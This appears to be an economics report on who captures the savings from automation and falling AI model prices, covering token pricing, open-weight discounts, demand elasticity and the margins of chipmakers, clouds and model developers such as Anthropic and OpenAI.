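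An early version of the study, *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), also estimated the effect on prices. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports the study's estimates as 0.37 for sales, 0.78 for profits and −0.05 for consumer prices. ITIF describes these as cents for each dollar spent, but they are elasticities, so 10% more automation raised profits by 7.8% and cut consumer prices by 0.5%.

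Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million and a profit of $10 million. Its existing buyers save about $0.5 million and its owners gain about $0.8 million, so buyers get roughly 40% of the total. If the starting profit is $5 million instead, the owners gain about $0.4 million and buyers get more than half. The calculation leaves out gains to new customers, and some of the extra profit may have to pay for the machines.

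A 0.5% price cut can raise sales by 3.7% only if customers switch easily between suppliers. These figures imply about 4.2% more units sold, an elasticity of about 8. That is plausible for a French firm taking orders from a German firm that makes nearly the same product, but much less plausible for a whole industry whose customers have no foreign alternative.

Industry-wide automation can also lower prices. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of growth, they used differences in how well robots suited each industry's tasks. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour worked and lowered the prices of those industries' products. They did not measure how buyers and owners split the savings.

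### One firm's advantage and everyone's saving

Under Cournot competition, as in the earlier four-firm example, a firm that alone has a cost saving passes on part of it. *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses a starker model in which firms compete on price and the best firm for each product serves that product's whole market. That firm sets its price just low enough to keep out the second-best firm, so the price equals the rival's cost, adjusted for any difference in quality.

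Suppose two firms make the same product, the leader at $10 a unit and its rival at $15. The leader charges $15, its rival's cost, and earns $5 a unit. If the leader's cost falls to $6, the price stays at $15 and the leader earns $9. If the rival's cost then falls to $8, the price falls to $8. In this model, the leader keeps its own cost savings as profit, and buyers benefit when the rival's cost falls.

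Each new version of a product improves its quality by a factor γ, and some firms can produce Δ times as much per worker as others. The table uses illustrative values of 1.3 for γ and 1.2 for Δ.

| Leading firm | Second-best firm | Markup | Profit as a share of sales, before overhead and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Less efficient | 1.56 | 36% |
| Efficient | Efficient | 1.30 | 23% |
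| Less efficient | Less efficient | 1.30 | 23% |
| Less efficient | Efficient | 1.08 | 8% |

The overhead of running many product lines limits a firm's size. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues suppose that this overhead fell, or that the best firms' advantage grew. Efficient firms then expand into more products. Productivity jumps as they replace weaker firms, and the average markup tends to rise because more sales go to firms with high markups. But each efficient firm competes with other efficient firms more often, so markups within a firm tend to fall.

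Benkard and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which sales moved to high-markup firms while markups within firms declined. The average markup can therefore rise because better firms grow, even if no firm raises its price.

In the model, tougher competition discourages innovation, because a firm that expects a strong rival on its next product has less reason to develop it. American productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 1988–1995 to 2.1% in 1996–2005, then fell to 0.4% in 2006–2019. When Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues fitted the model to American data, cheaper overhead accounted for 0.25 percentage points of the 0.42-point fall between the first period and the last. Cheaper overhead left households slightly worse off, by the equivalent of 0.12% of their consumption, while a larger efficiency advantage for the best firms left them 3.3% worse off.

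These losses depend on assumptions that suit some industries better than others. In the model, the number of firms is fixed and less efficient firms never learn to match the best ones. Memory chip makers, by contrast, learned much of what they knew from one another's production. When efficiency spreads this way, the leader's advantage is temporary and prices fall as rivals' costs fall.

### How the estimates fit together

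Even under the highest estimate of market power, buyers could have received most of the savings. Suppose the full cost of an average product, including a normal return on capital, fell by 1% a year relative to other prices from 1980 to 2016. A product that cost $99 and sold for $100 at the start would cost about $69 at the end. With a profit rate of 8%, it would sell for about $75. The price would have fallen by $25 and the cost by $30, a pass-through rate of about 0.83. If Benkard and colleagues are right that markups rose only modestly, the pass-through rate would probably be higher.

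So Nordhaus's figure may be several times too low for recent decades, but he could still be right that, across the economy and over long periods, most of the value of new technology reaches people other than the innovators. That average is a poor guide to any particular product. In the 133 categories of the consumer-goods study, the estimated saving stayed with makers and shops for at least 13 years. The study covers everyday goods that millions of people buy from well-known brands, and those buyers had become less inclined to look for a lower price.

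## How far AI model prices have fallen

The price of a given level of AI ability fell roughly a thousandfold in about two years, faster than any price in the five industries. Providers bill AI use by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. The price of a token fell far less, and businesses' total spending on AI reached a new peak in October 2026.

### What a customer pays for

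Companies that build AI into their software usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another. Providers usually charge by the token and quote separate prices per million tokens for input (the text the customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). Output costs more because a model reads a prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that output cost three times as much as input for the median model in 2025. Reasoning models also write intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

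Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens but $0.20 per million cached ones (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5*). The discount matters most for agents, which re-read their instructions and files at each step of a task. If an agent reads the same 100,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, that costs $20 at the full input price. With caching, it costs $0.50 to store the text at the first step and about $0.98 to read it back at the other 49.

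Individuals and office workers mostly pay a flat monthly fee, with limits on use. At $20 a month, a subscriber who uses 2 million tokens pays $10 per million, and one who uses 20 million pays $1 per million. TSE Reflect's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that large customers often spend more in total but less per token.

### Three prices that move differently

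Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 customer questions a month and uses 10,000 tokens on each. At $5 per million tokens, the monthly bill is $500. The price then falls 80%, to $1, and the shop replaces the chatbot with an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent uses ten times as many tokens, so the bill rises to $1,000. But the agent settles 80% of the questions, up from 30% with the chatbot. Meanwhile, another company has started selling a model as good as the old chatbot's for $0.10 per million tokens.

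| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 | −80% |
| Cheapest model as able as the first one, per million tokens | $5 | $0.10 | −98% |
| Cost per question | 5 cents | 10 cents | +100% |
| Cost per settled question | 16.7 cents | 12.5 cents | −25% |

All four figures are correct, but the shop's accountant sees only that the bill doubled. The FinOps Foundation (2026), an industry group for managing technology spending, reports that AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it deployed multi-agent systems. The price per token would have to fall about 70% to keep such a bill flat.

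The cost of a finished task is the most useful of these prices, but the evidence on it is thin and often comes from sellers. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, although input and output prices fell only 20%. Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task, and cached tokens became 60% cheaper. A customer who spent half of their bill on cached tokens would save 40% from the price changes alone.

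Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* describes a test that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, designed itself. A version of the model Kimi 2.6 that Harvey had trained further completed 15 of 100 legal tasks for $84, or $5.60 per completed task. Anthropic's Opus completed 14 for $954, or $68 per completed task.

### A thousandfold fall, and who noticed it

Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft and one partly at Amazon, collected prices from July 2023 to December 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. They matched the prices with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines scores on eight tests of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. For each level of the index, they tracked the cheapest model that reached it.

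Input tokens from a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much after two years. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also reports a roughly thousandfold fall. Customers could have saved at most that much, because the cheapest model with a given score may do worse on real work than on the tests, and not every customer would accept it as a replacement.

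Other estimates vary widely. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token for a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running a whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a given score. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models are bigger and reason at greater length.

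Most customers spent the savings from lower prices on better models. Throughout 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Television buyers similarly spent the savings from cheaper panels on bigger screens.

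List prices did not reflect the improvement in models. Developers of closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, usually keep a model's launch price for its whole life and charge about the same for the next version. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, found that changes in the price of the same model over time accounted for only 0.02% of all price variation. A matched-model index, the kind that understated the fall in microprocessor prices, would therefore have recorded almost no change.

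### Why the best models get cheaper more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three tiers and fitted a steady rate of decline to each. Economy model prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed almost no steady trend, which Du attributes to the premium for reasoning models. These cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

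Du attributes this premium to market power. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek then charged $0.55 for its reasoning model, R1. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently that expensive, nobody could profitably sell it at R1's price. The argument assumes that R1 was profitable and about as good as o1, but a price gap this large is hard to explain by cost alone.

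The finding on flagships is weaker than it looks because Du defines the tiers partly by price. A flagship must cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that gets much cheaper leaves the tier. The price of OpenAI's main model fell from $30 in March 2023 to $2 in April 2025, and Du counts that decline in the middle tier. Still, the finding is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' result that the newest models cost more to run each year. Someone who always buys the best model has benefited much less from the thousandfold fall in prices than someone whose needs stayed the same.

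### The open-weight discount

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company can run it and sell access. By late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts, and the site's total number of hosts had grown from 27 to 90 in about a year. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed models.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same index score. The discount was 85% to 91% in regressions that also controlled for features such as how much text a model can handle. Yet open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in both January and December 2025.

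Either the tests don't measure something that customers care about, or customers avoid open-weight models for other reasons, such as privacy, reputation and support. Lisk's estimates suggest that open-weight and closed models barely compete. When one product's price rises, customers shift about 15 times as strongly towards another product of the same kind as towards one of the other kind. The developer of a closed model can therefore charge far more than the hosts of an open one without losing most of its customers, much as AWS could with its cloud services.

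The companies that resell closed models don't compete on price either. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable general model, costs the same from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

### Prices in 2026

Two indexes track what customers pay on average. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* weights the prices of more than 300 open and closed models by how much customers use them. The index from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, uses transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

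*The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) shows that by May 2026, Google had raised the price of all its models and OpenAI's flagship price had risen again after a long decline. *AI行情乍現令人不安訊號* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index nearly doubled between its launch in December 2025 and May 2026. Many companies were encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, and some ranked employees by how many they used.

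Companies then began to pay closer attention to their AI spending. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their usage rankings in May and that other firms made cheaper models the default for employees. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described customers switching from Anthropic's most powerful model to cheaper alternatives. By early September, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Anthropic had also announced price cuts.

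*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by 22 October, Silicon Data's index had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, and Ramp's had fallen 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22. Silicon Data's index then fell faster, reaching $0.65 on 21 November, 69% below its peak.

List prices moved much less, as the table shows. The May prices come from Tunguz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) gives Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December, when the introductory rate was due to end. The Fable 5.2 price comes from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

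| Model | Price as of | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | $2 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | $4 | $20 |

Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than the previous version but still costs more per token than any of the May models in the table. The average customer paid about a third as much per token in late November as in late May. Most of that drop happened without a comparable fall in the top models' list prices.

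### What is behind the fall

The first cause is cheaper serving, and this part of the price decline is a cost saving passed on to customers. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its size from open-weight models, because hosts of the same model compete on price and so cannot charge much above cost. Better hardware cut the price of a given score by a factor of about 1.3 a year and better software by a factor of about 3, for a combined factor of about 3.9 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Across all models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which leaves a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 for shrinking margins and other causes.

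These numbers are rough. On one science test, the 90% confidence interval for the software factor runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Du attributes the entire fall to software and model design and none of it to chips, but that estimate is whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained, so it may also include cuts in margins. Chips cannot have contributed to the fall in 2026, since the cost of renting them rose.

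The second cause is competition, which forces sellers to pass on real savings. In a price war, such as the one in solar modules, sellers' shareholders also pay for part of the discount. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, notes that one cannot tell from a price list whether a cut reflects lower costs or a subsidy.

Caching is a real saving, because the provider skips work it has already done and charges less for cached tokens. But it also distorts the indexes. If an Opus 5.5 customer starts using agents and cached tokens rise from half to 90% of its input, its average input price falls 72%, from $2.10 to $0.58, with no change in any list price. Its total bill may well go up.

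When customers move to smaller models, the average price falls even if no seller cuts a price. Based on Ramp's figures, this shift lowered the average price by roughly 7% between early August and September, while OpenAI's average price fell 38% and Anthropic's 22%. The leading models' share of usage fell from 53% to about 45% over those weeks. In September they still took 67.7% of spending, so their tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as others, and the estimate assumes that this ratio was the same in August. Most of the drop must therefore have come from price cuts, caching and moves between models of the same class. Ramp's index excludes open-weight models, so switching to them cannot explain it.

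A customer who switches to a smaller model may still be benefiting from an earlier fall in costs, because small models can now do work that only the largest could do two years ago. In 2025, buyers spent such savings on more capable models. In 2026, more of them decided that the models they had were capable enough, and the average price fell.

### Does cheaper AI mean more spending?

Many people in the industry expect cheaper tokens to raise total spending. They cite the Jevons paradox, named after the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that coal consumption rose as coal was used more efficiently. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that each tenfold fall in the cost of AI expands the market more than tenfold.

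The claim depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant, then

tokens = k · p^(−ε), so spending = k · p^(1−ε)

where p is the price and k sets the size of the market. Spending rises when the price falls only if ε is above 1. At an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price raises spending by 8%. At 0.78, it lowers spending by 14%.

Both values come from OpenRouter data. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day and found that a host with a 1% lower price handled about 1.11% more tokens. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, probably below 1. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Lisk's estimate is 0.78 for groups of models from the same developer, or 1.10 under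 a different assumption about the size of the market.

These are short-run figures, and companies may take years to find new uses for cheaper AI. Customer-service teams accounted for 13.3% of the business AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Cheap, fast models suit customer-service chatbots, so this increase may be an early sign of a larger long-run response.

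Growth in use proves little by itself, because use has also grown without large price cuts. In Lisk's data, weekly tokens tripled in six months while the price of each model barely moved. In the spring, before most of the price cuts, employers surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI this year, up from $1,358 in 2025.

*Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers used 79% more paid tokens in November than in October and paid 39% less for each, so spending rose 8%. If the lower price caused all the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, so the true figure is lower. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens was flat in August and September while usage rose, and total AI spending grew only 1.65% in October. Phillips (2026),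 in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, quotes Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, as saying that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending the fastest. Their slowdown matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because 1% of businesses provide about 80% of the two companies' business revenue.

Jevons wrote about coal, and the equivalent in AI is computing power. If tokens get cheaper because each one takes less computing, total computing grows only when the elasticity of demand is above 1. If they get cheaper because developers accept lower margins, any increase in token use adds to demand for chips, even if the developers' revenue stays flat.

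## Who keeps the money along the AI supply chain

Most of the profit in AI now goes to the companies that make chips and memory. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the models, have fast-growing revenue, but neither made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. They are competing hard on price while a shortage of computing power lets their suppliers charge more.

A business might pay a software company whose product runs on Anthropic's Claude. The software company pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays Amazon or Google for computing, and those cloud providers pay for chips and memory. The table's figures for chip designers, foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and specialist clouds are older than the rest.

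| Layer | Operating margin | Main competitors | Time to add supply | Closest of the five industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, about 60% (year to January 2026) | AMD; Google's and Amazon's own chips | Depends on foundries and memory | Cloud computing |
| Foundries | TSMC, about 51% (2025) | Samsung, Intel | Two to four years | DRAM |
| Memory makers | SK Hynix, 80% (third quarter of 2026) | Samsung, Micron | Main new factories due in 2028 | DRAM |
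| Large clouds | AWS, 39% (third quarter of 2026) | Microsoft, Google | One to three years | Cloud computing |
| Specialist AI clouds | CoreWeave, 4% (third quarter of 2025) | Dozens | One to three years | Telecom bandwidth |
| Model developers | Anthropic, −3%; OpenAI, below −100% (third quarter of 2026) | Google, Meta, Chinese developers | Months for a new model, if chips are available | Television panels |
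| Firms that build on models | Varies widely | Thousands | Weeks | Television brands |

### Chips and memory

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models, and its operating margin has been above 50% for three financial years in a row. Many AI programs depend on its software tools, so customers who switch chips have to rewrite and test code, much as companies do when they leave a cloud provider. The largest buyers can afford to do that. Downing reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic has ordered Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

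Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, for both Nvidia and its rivals, so a customer who leaves Nvidia usually still pays TSMC. TSMC's main rivals outside China are Samsung and Intel, but neither matches it, so its margin could survive a glut better than the DRAM makers' could.

Switching chip designers does not free a buyer from the memory makers either. To write one token, a chip has to read the entire model from high-bandwidth memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. PitchBook says this is why Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Opus, and OpenAI six times as much on two of its models. The memory shortage therefore most affects output tokens, which are already the more expensive kind.

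SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit of about $60 billion was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of SK Hynix's sales had nothing to do with those two companies, but the comparison gives an idea of who has profited from the shortage.

### The price of renting a chip

Renting an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour during that year's shortage and around $2 by 2025, when many more chips were available. In 2026 chip rental prices rose again while token prices fell. Phillips expects AI to become still more expensive to provide, because borrowing costs are rising and more local governments are resisting data centres.

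Phillips concludes from the gap between the two prices that AI companies are selling below cost, and increasingly so. The price indexes cannot show this, because they leave out how many tokens a chip produces. Suppose a developer rents a chip for $2 an hour, and the chip produces 4 million tokens an hour, which sell for $1 per million. The developer takes in $4 an hour and keeps $2. A year later, the rent is $3 and a million tokens sell for 50 cents. If the chip still produces 4 million tokens an hour, the developer loses $1 an hour. If better software has tripled the chip's output, the developer takes in $6 an hour and keeps $3.

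Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software improves by a factor of about 3 a year, which makes the second outcome possible, though their range is wide. A developer's accounts are better evidence because they include both prices and the number of tokens a chip produces.

Some owners of rented chips benefit more than others. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist AI cloud, made an operating profit of $52 million on revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its interest bill was six times that profit. Most of what its customers paid went on to chip suppliers and lenders. Specialists also sell much of their capacity years ahead at a fixed price, so they gain from a rise in rental prices only on the capacity they haven't already sold. Like the fibre carriers of the late 1990s, they have borrowed heavily to build capacity much like their competitors'. If they overbuild, their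 creditors will end up subsidizing buyers, as the carriers' creditors did, but for a shorter time, because chips go out of date in a few years and fibre lasts for decades.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in a stronger position because they own other parts of the chain. They rent computing power to AI developers, sell the developers' models to their own cloud customers, and hold shares in some of the developers. Amazon and Google also design chips, so they avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin.

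### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its S-1 prospectus is the most detailed public account of a model developer's finances. The first version covered results through June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The figures below come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and the research firm Sacra.

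| | Second quarter, 2026 | Third quarter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Operating margin without stock pay and donation charges | 19% | 15% |

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the two quarters and spending on computing by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to suppliers of computing. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It said the short-term computing cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

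If the short-term computing cost about 50% more than long-term capacity, that premium would account for the ratio's whole drop from $2.08 to $1.72. The premium is a scarcity rent that goes to the chips' owners. Price cuts contributed less to the drop. Anthropic estimated that new model prices and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them the ratio would still have dropped to about $1.78. However, its cheaper Opus 5.5 was on sale for only part of the quarter.

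Anthropic's workers also received some of the money, through roughly $1.1 billion of pay in shares. This pay and the donation charges account for the difference of about $3.1 billion between the reported loss and the 15% margin.

Including agreements made in the weeks after the end of September, Anthropic had committed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and some of the contracts run for up to two decades. The first version of its S-1 gave no total, and journalists' counts ranged from $567 billion, in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), to nearly $800 billion, in Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

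Anthropic could get out of some of these deals. Its contracts with SpaceX can be ended on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026). But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that 70% of the $630 billion of deals in the first filing, or $441 billion, were non-cancellable.

Customers have promised Anthropic much less. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to customers who commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years.

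**Cloud marketplaces.** Lorica reports that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic records these sales gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure), Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while a company using net accounting would report revenue of $80. These commissions are one reason Anthropic's revenue overstates what it has to spend on chips and staff.

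### What the 85% margin measures

The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much more favorable number, which matches a simple calculation from Kahn's figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, which leaves 85% of revenue. This is the margin on running an existing model, before the cost of developing it and most other costs.

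Downing puts Anthropic's whole computing bill for those six months at $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents on computing to serve customers, 40 cents on other computing, mostly for research, and 50 cents on everything else, for an operating loss of about 4 cents. The split between serving and research is an estimate. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which exceeds Downing's total and so probably includes researchers' pay.

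A year earlier, Anthropic spent about $1 billion on serving and earned $1.16 billion in revenue, a cost of 88 cents per dollar of revenue. At that markup, the tokens it served in the first half of 2026 would have brought in about $2.7 billion, a sixth of what customers paid. Customers therefore did not receive all of the savings on serving costs. Some of the difference paid for better models, and the earlier 12% margin was far too small to fund the next one. But hosts of open-weight models, which compete on price, could not have kept as much of the savings.

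### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

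OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from one quarter to the next, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, so revenue growth is not yet reducing its losses. Part of the extra spending is for future models, which should bring in revenue later.

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and paid Microsoft close to half of that second amount, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the shortfall.

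Business customers now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). That is about 2.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue rate. As with televisions, advertising could eventually pay for part of what users receive.

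### Why profitable answers can come with overall losses

Training is a fixed cost that developers must pay repeatedly because a model loses most of its value within months. Lorica notes that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A developer that stopped training would soon have a high margin, but its sales would be falling.

In a 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in which each model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much to train. The last row below extends the example to a year in which training costs stop growing.

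| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Every model in the table is a good investment, but the company reports growing losses until the fourth year. The argument fails if a rival's model arrives early and takes the customers. It also assumes that a developer can stop raising its training budget without losing its lead. If every developer stops at once, their models may become so similar that the price falls and revenue never reaches $20 billion.

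The panel makers were in a similar position when they raced to build factories, and LG fared best. Anthropic may end up like LG, since it is close to breaking even and OpenAI is not.

### Firms that build on models

A company that sells an AI tool for lawyers or programmers buys tokens and adds its own software, data and support. Its gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. In *The State of AI 2025*, the venture-capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners put this margin at about 25% for the fastest-growing young AI companies and about 60% for steadier ones. Established software companies often have gross margins of 70–80%.

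These companies resemble television brands, which buy their most expensive component from a few suppliers and face many competitors. When token prices fall, every rival's costs fall too, so competition should force them to pass most of the saving to the final customer. A company can keep more if it finds a saving its rivals lack. In a test by Harvey, for example, a further-trained Kimi model cost a twelfth as much per completed task as Opus. Harvey's advantage would last until other legal-software companies did the same.

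Model developers are also moving into applications. Many of Anthropic's customers now use its own products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, as well as its API. A software company that competes with Claude Code may have to buy tokens from Anthropic at a price that includes Anthropic's margin.

### The case for commodity prices

The open-weight discount of about 90% is one reason to expect model prices to fall close to cost. Lorica adds that tools for customizing such models are getting simpler, which should let more companies replace a leading closed model for at least part of their work. Knowledge also spreads between developers when researchers change employers and through distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. DRAM makers learned from one another in a similar way, and buyers got most of the savings.

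Switching AI models is also easier than switching cloud providers. A program can often send the same text to a different model with small changes, and a company can test both models on its own tasks first. Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and their quick moves to its newest models suggest that they will switch to a better one.

The developers' long contracts could make a price war worse. A developer that rents chips by the hour saves money by using fewer of them, so the rent is part of its marginal cost. Under a non-cancellable contract, a developer pays even if the chips sit idle. The cost of one more answer is then close to zero, so a developer with spare capacity has the same reason to cut prices as solar and panel makers with idle factories.

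Weak demand could start a slump. Lorica points out that programmers, the early heavy users, may write more software when it gets cheaper, but an insurer has only so many claims to process. If most office work is like insurance claims, demand may grow too slowly to fill the capacity that developers have ordered. In that case customers would gain at investors' expense, as they did with surplus fibre.

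### The case for lasting rents

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among developers but expect pressure towards concentration. Developers have large economies of scale, because they can spread the cost of training a model over any number of users, and economies of scope, because the same model can write code and summarise contracts. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one or two firms, and that companies which own several layers of the chain could shut out rivals.

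Scale limits the number of firms. In a hypothetical market where customers pay $120 billion a year more than leading models cost to serve, four developers can survive if staying in the lead costs each of them $30 billion a year. If it costs $60 billion, only two can. Prices would then stay far above marginal cost, although most of that margin would pay for training. To earn a rent, developers also need something that a well-funded rival cannot buy.

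Computing power may be one such thing while it is scarce. A developer with cheap long-term capacity has lower costs than a rival that has to rent at short notice, and as long as the market needs the rival's output, the price has to cover the rival's costs. The Midwestern refiners kept their saving on cheap crude for the same reason. Anthropic is also starting to buy its own chips and equip its own data centres. But if the rental price of computing power falls, new rivals will pay the lower price while Anthropic is still paying the old one, as happened to the first owners of transatlantic cables.

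Customer data may protect developers for longer. An agent that has learned a company's files, procedures and past mistakes is harder to replace than a model that answers single questions. If that knowledge stays in the developer's own product, a customer who leaves has to teach a new system from scratch. Contracts with minimum spending make leaving even more costly.

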